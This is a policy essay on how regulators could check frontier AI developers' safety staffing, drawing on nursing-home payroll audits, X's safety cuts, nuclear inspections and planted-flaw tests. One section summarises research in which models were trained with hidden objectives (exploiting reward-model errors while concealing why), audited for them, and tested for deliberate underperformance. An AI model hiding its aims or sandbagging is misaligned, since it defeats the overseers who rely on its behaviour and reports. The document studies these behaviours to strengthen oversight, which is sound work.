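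*CMS Peels Back Curtain on Why Providers Receive PBJ Audits* (Skilled Nursing News, 2018) reports a spokesperson as saying that CMS changes its criteria for choosing homes every quarter, which should make audits harder to avoid. Because CMS chooses homes with suspicious data, the failure rate probably overstates the problem in the average home. Many errors also look more like carelessness than fraud. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that 78% of the homes that failed with a significant discrepancy had misreported mealtimes.

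### Extra nurses for the inspectors

The first year of payroll data showed that nursing homes' old self-reports had overstated staffing. In *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, Geng and Stevenson (2019), working with David Grabowski of Harvard, compared payroll hours from April 2017 to March 2018 with the self-reports and with inspection dates. Payroll hours were lower than self-reported hours for every type of nursing staff and every type of owner, according to HealthDay (2019). Staffing rose in the week before an annual inspection, peaked during the inspection and then fell.

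In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), Grabowski gave two explanations for why nursing homes' old forms showed more staff than their payroll records. Payroll records are harder to exaggerate than a form, and the old forms covered a time when homes actually had more staff than usual. An auditor could catch exaggeration by checking the form against payroll for the same period. That check wouldn't reveal a temporary increase in nurses, because the home had paid them, so the auditor would also need a record that covers the rest of the year.

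An AI developer could inflate its safety headcount before an annual review by lending forty engineers to the safety team for a month. If the regulator collected monthly staffing records, it would see them arrive and leave.

Daily records also show shortages that an average hides. The study covered more than 15,000 homes, and 54% of them reached their expected total staffing on fewer than one day in five. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that staffing was about 17% lower at weekends, and registered nurse staffing was 38% lower. A senior official of the industry's trade association told KFF Health News that homes have fewer activities and more visiting relatives at weekends, and that outcomes for residents matter more than staffing. His point about outcomes is reasonable, but a regulator of frontier AI can't wait for catastrophes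 to happen before judging whether a developer has enough safety staff.

CMS's staffing ratings for nursing homes use quarterly averages, which can hide understaffed days. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that 7% of homes reported staffing below federal minimums, such as having a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day, on at least 30 days in 2018. Similarly, a developer that promises to review alerts round the clock could have an adequate average but nobody on duty on Sunday nights. A regulator would want to know how many staff worked the worst-staffed shift of the quarter as well as the average.

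### What the payroll data still miss

In 2021 the inspector general called CMS's checks on nurse staffing "robust". Five years later, the same office's audit *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026) examined a sample of 100 entries for registered nurses in March 2024. In 45 cases the nursing homes' records did not support the reported hours, and in two more the homes produced no documents. The auditors estimated from this sample that homes had misreported the hours of 42% of registered nurses, but that the unsupported hours were only 5% of the total.

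Nearly half the individual entries in care homes' payroll data can be wrong while the national total is off by about a twentieth. If an AI developer's figures were as accurate, a regulator could be fairly confident that a quarter of the safety staff had gone, but would not notice a cut of 3%. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, lists many kinds of error, including hours that nobody worked, hours worked off site and hours worked by nurses without a proper licence, but also real hours that homes had failed to report.

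The inspector general's four recommendations were all still open when it last updated its page on the audit. One called for auditors to check whether homes had corrected the faults found last time. A regulator with five to ten frontier developers to watch could make this check every quarter.

Staffing data help enforce a rule only if someone compares them with it. US federal law requires nursing homes to provide eight hours of registered nursing a day. But the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) alerts state inspectors only to homes that report days with none, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Use of Staffing Data To Inform State Oversight of Nursing Homes*, so a home with a registered nurse for one hour a day would not be flagged. The Inspector General asked CMS to tell states about every home that appeared to break the rule, and CMS disagreed.

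A steady headcount can also hide turnover. CMS calculates turnover at nursing homes from the codes that each home gives its workers. When some homes switched payroll companies, their codes changed and all their employees appeared to be new. CMS now requires homes to link old and new codes. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* argues that the official turnover figures still miss a growing number of short-term workers. An AI developer could likewise report 40 safety researchers every quarter while half were on three-month contracts.

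### Compulsory questions to technology companies

Social media companies also employ safety staff, and a regulator has already made one company disclose how many it cut. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, dismissed much of its staff and later renamed it X. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, can issue a notice that legally requires a platform to explain how it protects users. She sent X a notice about online hate in June 2023 and published the company's answers in a January 2024 report.

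| Safety staff at X | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Of these, engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Of these, moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Of these, moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The total number of staff fell by less than a third because most were contract moderators, and X kept most of those. But it lost four in five of its engineers, who build the tools that moderators use. A regulator that had asked only for the total would have missed this loss, which was the biggest. X also told the Commissioner that it had become 20% slower to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% slower for private messages, though the staff cuts may not explain all of the slowdown.

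X did not properly answer several questions in an earlier notice about child sexual exploitation, including how many safety staff remained, and the Commissioner fined it A$610,500 in October 2023. X argued in court that the notice had been addressed to Twitter, Inc., which no longer existed after a merger, but the Federal Court rejected this argument a year after the fine. Even when X did answer, it supplied the figures itself, and the Commissioner had no payroll data to check them against.

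The European Union routinely collects staff numbers. Article 42 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report every six months how many people moderate content for each official EU language, with their qualifications, training and support. X's first report listed 2,294 moderators who worked in English, but only one in Dutch and one in Polish. Its next report showed almost 20% fewer moderators, and coverage of seven EU languages instead of eleven. The European Commission could find these reductions by comparing the two reports, without needing a leak, and they led it to demand more information from X in May 2024.

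Comparing companies was harder. X explained that its 2,294 moderators handled cases from the whole world, not just Europe. Other platforms decided for themselves whom to count. The Commission has since prescribed a common template, and the first reports to use it were due in early 2026. An AI regulator could avoid some of this trouble by prescribing a template before companies start reporting.

Under a 2022 consent order, a binding settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Twitter had to run a privacy and security programme. After the layoffs that November, the FTC wrote to the company's lawyers that it was worried about the effect on users' data, and asked whether Twitter still had the staff and resources to comply. A regulator would ask the same question about an AI developer's approval. In a September 2023 court filing, the government cited testimony that the departures had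 left nobody responsible for more than a third of the controls in the privacy programme.

The number of safety tasks with no named person may be more useful than a headcount. If a developer's baseline lists 60 safety tasks and 20 have no one assigned, the regulator knows which work has probably stopped, whatever the total number of staff. The developer could easily fill the gaps on paper by assigning all 20 tasks to one person, so the regulator should also ask how many tasks each person has.

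Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused the FTC of using its inquiry to harass Musk for political reasons. They counted more than 350 demands in about three months, some of them for his internal communications. Staffing questions that follow a controversial takeover will look like punishment to some people. The EU's reports provoke less of this suspicion because every large platform has to answer the same questions on the same dates.

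### What counts as safety staff

Suppose that an AI developer has 40 people who do nothing but safety work, 120 who spend half their time on it, and 400 engineers who spend 10%. It could truthfully report 40 dedicated staff or 560 people who work on safety. In full-time equivalents, it has

40 + (120 × 0.5) + (400 × 0.1) = 140.

Now suppose the developer dismisses 20 of the dedicated staff and asks the engineers to spend 15% of their time on safety instead of 10%.

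| Definition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated staff | 40 | 20 |
| Full-time equivalents | 140 | 140 |
| People who do any safety work | 560 | 540 |

The developer has lost half its safety staff by the first definition and nobody by the second, and either could be the better description. If the engineers do the extra work and know how to do it, safety may even improve, as Musk would expect. But four hundred people who each spend six hours a week on safety will struggle to investigate a new kind of deception, which may take one person months of undivided attention.

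The full-time equivalents also depend on a guess about how engineers divide their time. Payroll records show that an engineer worked in March but not on what, whereas a nurse on shift in a nursing home is nearly always nursing. If the 400 engineers spent 5% of their time on safety before the dismissals, the total was 120, and payroll records would not reveal the mistake. Few software engineers fill in timesheets, and those who had to would soon learn what their managers wanted them to record.

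CMS mostly avoids such guesses by counting all of a person's hours under their primary role. Under that rule, none of the 400 engineers would count as safety staff. The 120 people who split their time equally could be included or left out, so the developer would have 160 safety staff or 40. CMS lets nursing homes divide the hours of workers who regularly do several jobs, as long as they use a "reasonable methodology". It also counts some nurses who do mainly administrative work. LTCCC, an advocacy group for residents, criticised this in *Nursing home staffing 2017 Q4* and published its own figures without those nurses.

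A regulator could ask for staff counts under all three definitions, broken down by function, and treat only the count of dedicated staff as firmly established. For part-time work, it could accept hours backed by records, such as shifts on the alert rota, signed safety reviews and tests run. This would miss some real work, such as an engineer informally talking a colleague out of a dangerous idea. The developer would have to keep the same definitions from one quarter to the next, or recalculate the old figures when it changed them. Otherwise, it could report growth in a quarter when it closed a research group, by renaming a product team "trust and safety" in the same quarter.

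AI agents should not count as staff in any of these figures, because a developer can start a thousand agents in an afternoon, which would make the figures meaningless. The agents' contribution is easier to see in the record of computing power.

### Money

Accounts are a convenient source because companies already keep them and auditors already check them. But they show what a company spent, and spending on pay can rise faster than the number of staff. The health inspector general's *Analysis of Selected Nursing Facilities' Use of Medicaid Reimbursement for Direct Care* compared 2018 with 2021 at 26 nursing facilities. Spending on the pay of care staff rose at 17 of them and nursing hours per resident fell at 18, so at least nine facilities spent more on pay while providing fewer hours per resident. The sample was small, and the pandemic distorted the second year. However, the Center for Health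 Care Strategies' *Understanding nursing home spending and staff levels in the context of recent recommendations on staffing* describes an analysis of a national sample that found no association between the share of revenue homes spent on nursing staff and nursing hours per resident.

Safety payroll would probably be an even more misleading measure than headcount, because frontier developers compete hard for a few specialists, which can drive up salaries. If salaries double and a developer raises its safety payroll by half, it can afford a quarter fewer people.

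US prosecutors judge compliance spending more sensibly, by comparing it with a company's other spending. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, updated in September 2024, lists questions they ask when deciding how to treat a company accused of a crime. They ask how the resources and technology available for compliance compare with those elsewhere in the company, and whether there is an imbalance between what it spends on finding market opportunities and what it spends on detecting risks. They also ask whether the company has refused compliance staff's requests for resources, and why.

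Comparing safety spending with research spending would expose some developers whose safety budgets are growing. If a developer raises its safety spending from $50 million to $75 million while its research budget goes from $1 billion to $3 billion, safety spending falls from 5% of the research budget to 2.5%. That doesn't prove that $75 million is too little, because a model that costs three times as much isn't necessarily three times as dangerous. The Justice Department sets no minimum ratio and leaves prosecutors to judge a company's explanation. An AI regulator might learn more from refused requests. If the head of evaluations asked for five more testers and was turned down twice, the regulator would know that someone inside the company thought the team was too small.

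### Computing power

Safety researchers can do little experimental work without computing power. The EU's Code of Practice includes it among the resources a developer must allocate, and OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team a percentage of computing power rather than a number of posts. There should be good evidence of whether a developer has kept such a pledge, because developers use scheduling software to divide their chips among teams. This software typically records who submitted each job, for which project, on how many chips, and when it was queued, started and finished.

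Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the number of hours. A developer with 10,000 chips has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If safety projects used 144,000 chip-hours, they used 2% of the total. The regulator could check the total against electricity use or the cloud company's invoices, much as CMS takes the number of nursing home residents from a separate source.

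It would be much harder to check whether a job was for safety. Late in development, a developer trains a model to follow instructions, and the same training teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose this takes 576,000 chip-hours, or 8% of the month's total. If the developer labels all of it "alignment", the safety share rises from 2% to 10%, though nobody has done any additional safety work. The label would be partly accurate, because a model that ignores its instructions is dangerous. But the developer would want to do this training even without a regulator, since nobody would pay for the model otherwise.

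A regulator could require the person who starts each computing job to state its main purpose, and require the software to keep that original label. This would prevent the developer from relabelling a year's work in the week before a report. An auditor could pick fifty "safety" jobs at random and check what each one measured. A job belongs under product work if it would have counted as a success for making the model more popular but no safer.

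Even an accurately reported share of chip-hours can mislead, because some chips are faster than others. If all the safety jobs ran on old chips that were a third as fast as the rest, their 2% of chip-hours would amount to about 0.7% of the calculations. A safety team that gets its full allocation only when nobody else wants it, at night and after each launch, may also not finish its tests before the launch. The regulator could detect this by using the log to compare how long safety jobs and product jobs had waited.

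A small share of computing power may also be enough. At half an hour each on one chip, all 1,601 attempts in Anthropic's study of automated safety researchers would have taken about 800 chip-hours, or roughly 0.01% of the month's total in the example above. This leaves out the computing power needed to run the agents themselves. A developer might double such research without visibly changing its percentages. Computing power is therefore more useful for checking a specific promise than for measuring effort in general. If a developer states in its safety case that a monitor reads all of a model's work, a log of the monitor running on only a tenth of it is very strong evidence that the claim is false.

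### Estimates from outside

Outsiders without access to payrolls or logs have to guess. They can search a professional networking site for people who list a safety job at a company, but profiles are often out of date, and contractors may not name their client. Papers name the researchers, but only some months after the work is done, and people who review alerts or secure the network seldom publish. Former employees know more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of future, more general AI, and that about 16 remained. That was one person's estimate, and it used a narrow definition. OpenAI would have counted many more people as safety staff.

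Companies have volunteered few figures when asked. The Future of Life Institute compared how eight developers govern risk, using documents from 2025, and gives the size of the safety staff for only one, the Chinese developer Z.ai. It has 20 to 30 technical full-time equivalents in three teams. One is the post-training team, and post-training usually makes a model more useful as well as safer. The teams preferred not to disclose their mission and scope, so outsiders can't tell how many of those people another company would count as safety staff. For Anthropic, the comparison names several safety teams but gives no numbers.

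Published policies are easier to assess than staff, money or computing power. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and at least half of the developers scored zero on the criterion for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues warn that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does. A developer could lose its whole evaluation team without any change in its score.

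Outside estimates are still useful as a warning. If six of the ten people known to work on a company's biological risk team change their online profiles within a month to show they have left, a regulator has good reason to ask for the payroll, even if the original count of ten was wrong.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Developers could reasonably object to handing over such records, because their staff have a right to privacy and rivals would want to know where a developer puts its best people and most of its chips.

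Nursing homes protect workers' privacy by reporting each one under a code instead of a name. The code must not contain a social security number or anything else that identifies the person. CMS can follow the code from quarter to quarter and calculate turnover, while the public gets daily totals for each home and type of job. This would protect AI staff less well, because their teams are small. If a company's only expert on pathogens announced her resignation in June, anyone with the file could tell which code was hers. The coded records should therefore stay with the regulator or an auditor, and the public should see only totals.

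Computing logs are more commercially sensitive. A competitor who saw a long job on 50,000 chips could tell that a large model was coming and roughly when. The regulator doesn't need the logs to check the safety share, so an external auditor could keep them and report only that share, the waiting times and the number of mislabelled jobs. But the regulator would have to write the definitions itself, because an auditor paid by the developer might accept generous ones.

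Ranges are another common compromise, but they can hide large cuts. A company that reported "20 to 30" safety staff, as Z.ai did, could lose more than a quarter of them, going from 29 to 21, without changing its answer. The auditor could keep the exact number and tell the regulator if it fell more than 10% below the approved level, while the public saw only the range.

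## Testing whether the safety staff can still do the work

A developer could report 40 safety staff every quarter and still lose the few who were good at finding dangerous faults. A regulator would notice the loss only by watching the staff at work or setting them a problem whose answer it already knew. In a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Sullivan, Park and colleagues (2015) proposed a similar approach to overseeing the local authorities that would respond to a radiation emergency. Regulators would judge how well an authority performed and examine its plans and training only if it could not show adequate performance.

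The NRC already tests the people who run reactors, handle emergencies and guard the plants.

### Examinations for reactor operators

Licensed US reactor operators must keep passing examinations. They take an operating test every calendar year and a comprehensive written examination once in every 24-month training programme, according to the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024). In the operating test, crews deal with simulated accidents in a copy of their control room, and each operator carries out set tasks alone. The usual pass mark for the written examination is 80%.

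An operator who fails the examination normally comes off shift, gets more training and sits another. Federal regulations (eCFR) require operators to pass before renewing their licences. The NRC also records a performance deficiency if more than 20% of a plant's operators or crews fail, and may inspect the whole training programme if the failure rate reaches 50%.

The plant writes, runs and marks these examinations itself. The NRC collects the results every year, and every two years it sends at least two inspectors, usually for a week. They review the questions, watch crews in the simulator and check whether the plant's examiners notice the crews' mistakes. If the NRC loses confidence in a plant's examinations, for example because someone leaked the questions, it can set its own.

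This takes only about 96 hours of inspectors' time every two years. But the plant knows the date in advance, and the people who write the questions work for a company that wants good results. Crews also take the examination in different weeks, so early crews could tell later ones what to expect. Plants therefore write several versions, and inspectors check how many questions recur. An instructor can still teach mainly what the examination usually covers.

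An AI developer could test its alert reviewers in much the same way, using old conversations that experts have already classified. The regulator would check the questions and the marking.

### Emergency exercises with a published score

Every two years, each US nuclear plant has to run a full emergency exercise while NRC inspectors watch. The staff have to decide how serious the simulated accident is, estimate the radiation dose, recommend what the public should do, and notify the local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency.

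The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) instructs the inspectors to note any weaknesses but not reveal them until the plant has finished its own critique and presented it to senior managers. If the critique misses a weakness that the inspectors saw, they can treat the omission as a further failing. The exercise therefore also tests whether the plant can recognise its own mistakes.

Inspectors watch for prompting, where someone running the exercise hides a participant's weakness by giving them a hint. They may also ask for another exercise if the plant recently rehearsed much the same scenario with the same people.

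Every quarter, plants also report the percentage of classifications, notifications and recommendations that staff made correctly and on time over the previous two years, and the NRC publishes the figure. A plant that falls below the long-standing threshold of 90% may receive extra inspections, and below 70% the NRC has to take specific action. A separate indicator shows how many key staff have taken part in drills. Under NRC guidance, a drill counts towards it only if somebody assessed their performance.

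The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how the agency checked its indicators before relying on them. In data from 70 plants in the 1990s, the plants with low drill scores were generally those whose emergency preparedness was already deteriorating. The NRC also tested several other indicators on 17 plants. These distinguished the best plants from the worst but were less effective at telling average plants apart. A published score for AI developers would probably have the same limitation, and might reveal a collapse but not a gradual decline.

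The NRC set the first threshold for many of its indicators so that about 95% of plants would meet it. That makes sense in an industry with decades of experience. If an AI regulator did the same with five to ten developers, it would approve whatever most of them already do.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Every three years the NRC stages a mock attack on each nuclear plant. During a first week, inspectors tour the plant, study where the guards are and work through possible attacks on a model of the site. With help from active-duty special forces, they design attacks aimed at the plant's weak points. In a later week, mock attackers with laser equipment and blank-firing weapons try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. A second group of guards protects the plant from real threats during the exercise.

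If the attackers "destroy" all of the chosen equipment, the NRC rates the exercise ineffective, records a deficiency and has the plant fix the problem. Guards lost this way in two of the 33 exercises held in 2025, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. They never lost more than two exercises a year between 2018 and 2025, and the NRC rated every loss as having very low security significance.

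Such results could mean that the guards are good or that the test is too easy. The plant gets the attack plan about two weeks ahead so that it can arrange the simulation and challenge anything it considers unrealistic. The test then depends on nobody passing the plan to the guards. Industry bodies also manage the attackers, though the NRC and military advisers oversee them. By contrast, undercover testers reportedly got mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 95% of attempts. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* makes this comparison but cautions that the methods differed. The screeners had no warning, which may explain some of the gap.

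NRC staff wrote in a background paper that the mock attacks, even with advance notice, reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in a plant's security plans. But in April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that plants should run the exercises themselves after 2028, while the agency observes. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will also stop calling exercises effective or ineffective. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, said those labels had encouraged both sides to think about winning instead of learning. He expected the plants to make the attacks more realistic because "they know their facilities better than we do."

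Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, predicted a "dog-and-pony show, akin to a professional wrestling match", according to the Bangor Daily News (2026). A regulator that wants to know whether guards have become worse needs to score them and have someone other than the plant design the attack, though Groom may be right that guards learn more when nobody keeps score. The NRC paper lists independent attackers, standard equipment and scenarios written by the agency as protections against conflicts of interest, and none of these applies when the agency watches a plant's own exercise.

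### The British rule on qualified people

British nuclear sites must also ensure, under Licence Condition 12, that only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" do work that could affect safety. The people who directly control the most important operations need a formal appointment as well, and ONR, the nuclear regulator, can have them removed from that role if it considers them unfit.

ONR's inspection guide *Licence Condition 12* suggests that inspectors pick a role from the staffing baseline and ask the site to show how it knew that the person in that role was competent before they started. Inspectors check that the person's training and assessments haven't expired. They may also walk round the plant with the person, ask them to explain their job and compare the answer with the written description. A site can excuse someone from a course, but it should still assess them to the same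 standard. Someone who isn't yet fully competent can do the work under supervision or with restricted duties.

An inspector could already use this method at an AI developer. If the baseline listed someone able to test whether a model conceals its reasoning, the inspector could ask that person to describe the last such test and what would have changed their mind about the result. A newcomer might struggle to answer, even one with a senior title. However, the site sets the standard of competence, and most AI safety work has no accepted standard to compare it with. Someone may also explain a test fluently without being able to find a fault.

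### Searching a model for a hidden objective

An experiment at Anthropic came closer to testing that ability. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a secret aim and asked teams of researchers to find it.

Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to avoid revealing why. The model also exploited errors on the list that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had learned the general aim and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

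Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers and used interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal calculations. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find the aim.

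This makes access look very important, but only one team failed, and it may have been less skilled. The invented documents were also in the training data, where a search could find them. If a model developed a bad aim by accident, there might be no such documents.

Researchers later tried to automate the search and make it repeatable. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues gave the same puzzle to an AI agent, which solved it in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

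*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single puzzle with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well alone did little to help the agent. The agent also detected behaviours more easily when models had learned them from documents rather than from demonstrations. Two tests with the same number of planted flaws may therefore differ greatly in difficulty, so a regulator should try the flaws out before setting a pass mark.

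A team can also fail by wrongly suspecting a model of underperforming on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues asked investigators to pick out the models that were doing this. The investigators could not reliably tell them from ordinary models. The most promising method was a little extra training to bring out a model's full ability, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too, which made them look as if they had been underperforming on purpose.

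### Planting flaws for a developer's own staff

Marks and colleagues tested whether anyone could detect a hidden aim. A regulator could use the same design to check whether a particular developer's staff can still do so. In such a planted-flaw test, assessors would hide known faults and count how many the staff found.

The assessors would train a different flaw into each of several copies of a model and leave other copies unchanged. They would give all the copies to staff picked at random from the baseline, because the developer would otherwise send its best people. The staff would have their usual tools and access, and a fixed time, such as two weeks, to report which copies were flawed and why. Before learning the answers, they would write down what they thought they had missed, as staff at nuclear plants do after an emergency exercise.

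Assessors could also plant a dangerous conversation in the alert queue, leave a hole in the network rules of an isolated test system, or insert a false result into a practice safety case. The alert queue is the easiest place to test without warning, because reviewers see new conversations all day and wouldn't know which one was planted.

The planted flaws must be harmless. An assessor can teach a model to secretly recommend chocolate, but shouldn't teach one to help with biological weapons to test whether staff notice. Assessors must also keep the altered models away from customers. They must retire each flaw once staff have seen the answer, because developers would otherwise soon train their staff to find flaws from earlier tests. Staff who suspect a test should still report every fault in the usual way, in case it is real.

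Developers would have good reason to complain about the time this takes. If six people spend two weeks on a test twice a year, it takes 24 person-weeks, or a little over 1% of the annual working time of a 40-person team. That seems acceptable, particularly as the staff would get some practice. Designing the flaws may take more effort, because the designers need enough expertise to hide them from other experts.

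### How many flaws to plant

One planted flaw is too few for a regulator to test the safety staff reliably, because a team that finds only half of all flaws would still find it half the time.

Suppose instead that assessors plant ten flaws and the team has to find at least seven. If it finds each flaw with probability *p*, and finding one doesn't affect its chance of finding another, the probability that it finds exactly *k* is

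C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flaws from ten. For a team that finds half of all flaws, each of the 1,024 possible patterns of hits and misses is equally likely. Of these, 120 have seven hits, 45 have eight, 10 have nine and one has ten. That makes 176 passing patterns, or about 17%. The same calculation for a team that finds 80% of flaws gives about 88%.

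| Test | Chance of passing if the team finds 80% of flaws | 65% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw, must find it | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Ten flaws, must find seven | 88% | 51% | 17% |
| Twenty flaws, must find fourteen | 91% | 42% | 6% |

Testing a team on ten flaws will usually reveal that its detection rate has fallen from 80% to 50%. It is much worse at revealing a smaller decline, since a team that has slipped to 65% still passes about half the time. Even with twenty flaws, that team would pass 42% of the time.

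A good team will sometimes fail by bad luck. With ten flaws, a team that finds 80% of flaws on average fails about 12% of the time, and if tested every quarter, it has a 40% chance of failing at least once a year. A regulator that withdrew approval after one failure would punish many competent developers. Allowing a second attempt with ten new flaws would cut the good team's chance of failing to about 1.5%, but it would also raise the chance of passing to 31% for a team that finds only 50%. It would be better to treat a single failure as a reason to look more closely, and to combine the results of several tests before drawing a conclusion.

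The formula also assumes that the ten flaws are independent. If they were all versions of the same trick, a team would find either all of them or none, depending on whether it knew the trick, so the test would be little better than one with a single flaw. Assessors should vary both the behaviour and how they train it into the model. They also need to count false alarms, because a team could find all ten flaws by calling every model faulty.

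Planting alerts costs much less than training models, so a regulator could use more alerts than models. With 100 planted alerts over a quarter, a team that catches 80% would usually score between 72% and 88%. If the team's catch rate fell to 65%, its score would normally drop below that range.

### Drills and repeated evaluations

A drill can directly test a safety case's claims about speed. To test OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for dismissing a serious alert or pausing the model, an assessor could trigger such an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and record when someone acknowledged it, when they reached a decision and whether the decision was right. Some drills should use alerts that ought to be dismissed, because otherwise a team could pass every drill by always pausing the model.

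One drill a year would reveal little. If the on-call arrangements fail on one night in four, one drill has a 25% chance of exposing the problem, while twelve drills on randomly chosen nights have a 97% chance. The developer could set up a small training run for these drills to avoid interrupting an expensive one each time.

Assessors could also repeat a random sample of the developer's own evaluations. Suppose the developer ran 200 evaluations in a year and got 20 wrong. Assessors who repeated 20 chosen at random would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of the faulty ones.

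Anyone comparing results would have to allow for chance. If a model succeeds on 30% of tasks, two properly conducted evaluations of 200 tasks each can easily differ by up to nine percentage points. A larger gap would be a reason to ask questions, though it might come from a different setting rather than a mistake.

Reproducing an evaluation's result shows that the original evaluation was sound, but the people who ran it may have left. The regulator could ask the current staff to repeat one of last year's evaluations while an assessor watches. If nobody can get it to run, or nobody can explain why it uses those tasks, the developer has lost a capability that it still appears to have from its old report.

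### Whether AI tools belong in the test

Safety staff increasingly work with AI agents, so the main score should measure how well the staff and their tools perform together. A test without the agents would not reflect how the team now works. Airlines likewise judge pilots on flights with an autopilot, though pilots must also show that they can cope when it fails.

To find out what the people contribute, the regulator could also run the tools alone on the same flaws. If the team finds eight out of ten with its tools and the tools find seven by themselves, the developer could probably dismiss most of the team without much effect on the score. That result might justify using fewer people for this task, but it might also mean that the flaws were too similar to those the tools had already learned to find.

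Assessors could also plant the flaw in a tool, for example by altering a monitoring agent so that it ignores one kind of deception, and then see whether the staff notice. This matters because an agent may share blind spots with the model it checks. Staff who accept whatever the agent reports would do badly in this test, even though they would do well in the ordinary one.

If the staff never work without tools, a low score without them shouldn't count as a failure. But the regulator should record which tools the team used in the test, and repeat it when the developer replaces an important one. Otherwise a developer could keep relying on a score that depended on an agent it had since switched off.

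### What these tests miss

Tests with planted flaws measure how carefully people search for something they know may be there. Research judgement also includes deciding what to look for, and it may take years to find out who decided well. A regulator could get some evidence sooner by asking safety staff to write down, before each new model, which faults they expect and how serious they will be, then comparing these predictions with the faults found. However, a few models a year would give only a small sample, and a team could protect its record by predicting only obvious faults.

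Willingness to object is even harder to test, because an exercise with a planted flaw doesn't recreate the pressure of reporting a real one the day before a launch, when doing so may annoy the chief executive. Assessors could plant a flaw in a genuine launch review, with only one or two senior people aware of it, and see whether anyone tried to stop the launch. This would work only a few times before staff began to suspect that every awkward discovery was a test. If there are records of launches that safety staff delayed, they would be better evidence.

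Assessors also cannot plant a risk that nobody has thought of. They could get closer by taking a fault that one developer has just discovered and testing the other developers on it before they hear about it. But the regulator would have to keep quiet about a real danger during the test, so it could do this only with faults that were safe to leave unreported for a week or two.

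## Inspectors, auditors and staff testimony

Payroll data can show that a developer still employs its safety evaluators, and a planted-flaw test can show that they are still good at finding faults. Neither would show whether managers ignore the evaluators, or whether the evaluators spend most of the week helping to launch products. Somebody has to talk to the staff and watch how managers make decisions to find that out. Nuclear and bank regulators do this by assigning officials to one company for years. Auditors do it on shorter visits, and some AI developers have recently let outside evaluators work in their offices.

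### Officials assigned to one company

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has long kept at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. The plant must give them an office and let them go almost anywhere without delay. Federal rules also forbid plant employees from warning one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Resident inspectors attend the meetings where managers decide which repairs can wait, so they may hear an engineer object to a postponed repair and see whether the manager listens.

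Bank supervisors work in larger teams. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest US banking groups. They spent most of their time reading the banks' reports, some of which arrived daily, but they could also demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. Economists who described this work gave "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" as a typical question. A supervisor who asked an AI developer's head of safety the same question the day after a launch might learn that two evaluators had asked for a week's delay.

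Officials don't have to be based at an AI developer to supervise it. One US bank regulator permanently stations staff at the largest banks, while British regulators mostly do not. AI developers do most of their work on computers, so officials could do much of the supervision remotely. But they would probably have to examine a model's weights on the developer's premises, because a second copy elsewhere would be easier to steal.

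Peter Wills, a legal scholar, argued in 2025 that governments should supervise frontier AI developers in this way, with the power to delay or reverse a model's release. A company can prepare for the same written questions every year, but not for a supervisor who may ask about anything. Supervision is also useful for hazards that can grow between releases, when a developer uses its newest models for its own research and has no upcoming launch to prompt an inspection.

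The cost seems manageable. A team of 15 to 20 people for each of five to ten developers would take 75 to 200 people in total. At $300,000 per person, each developer's team would cost $4.5 million to $6 million a year.

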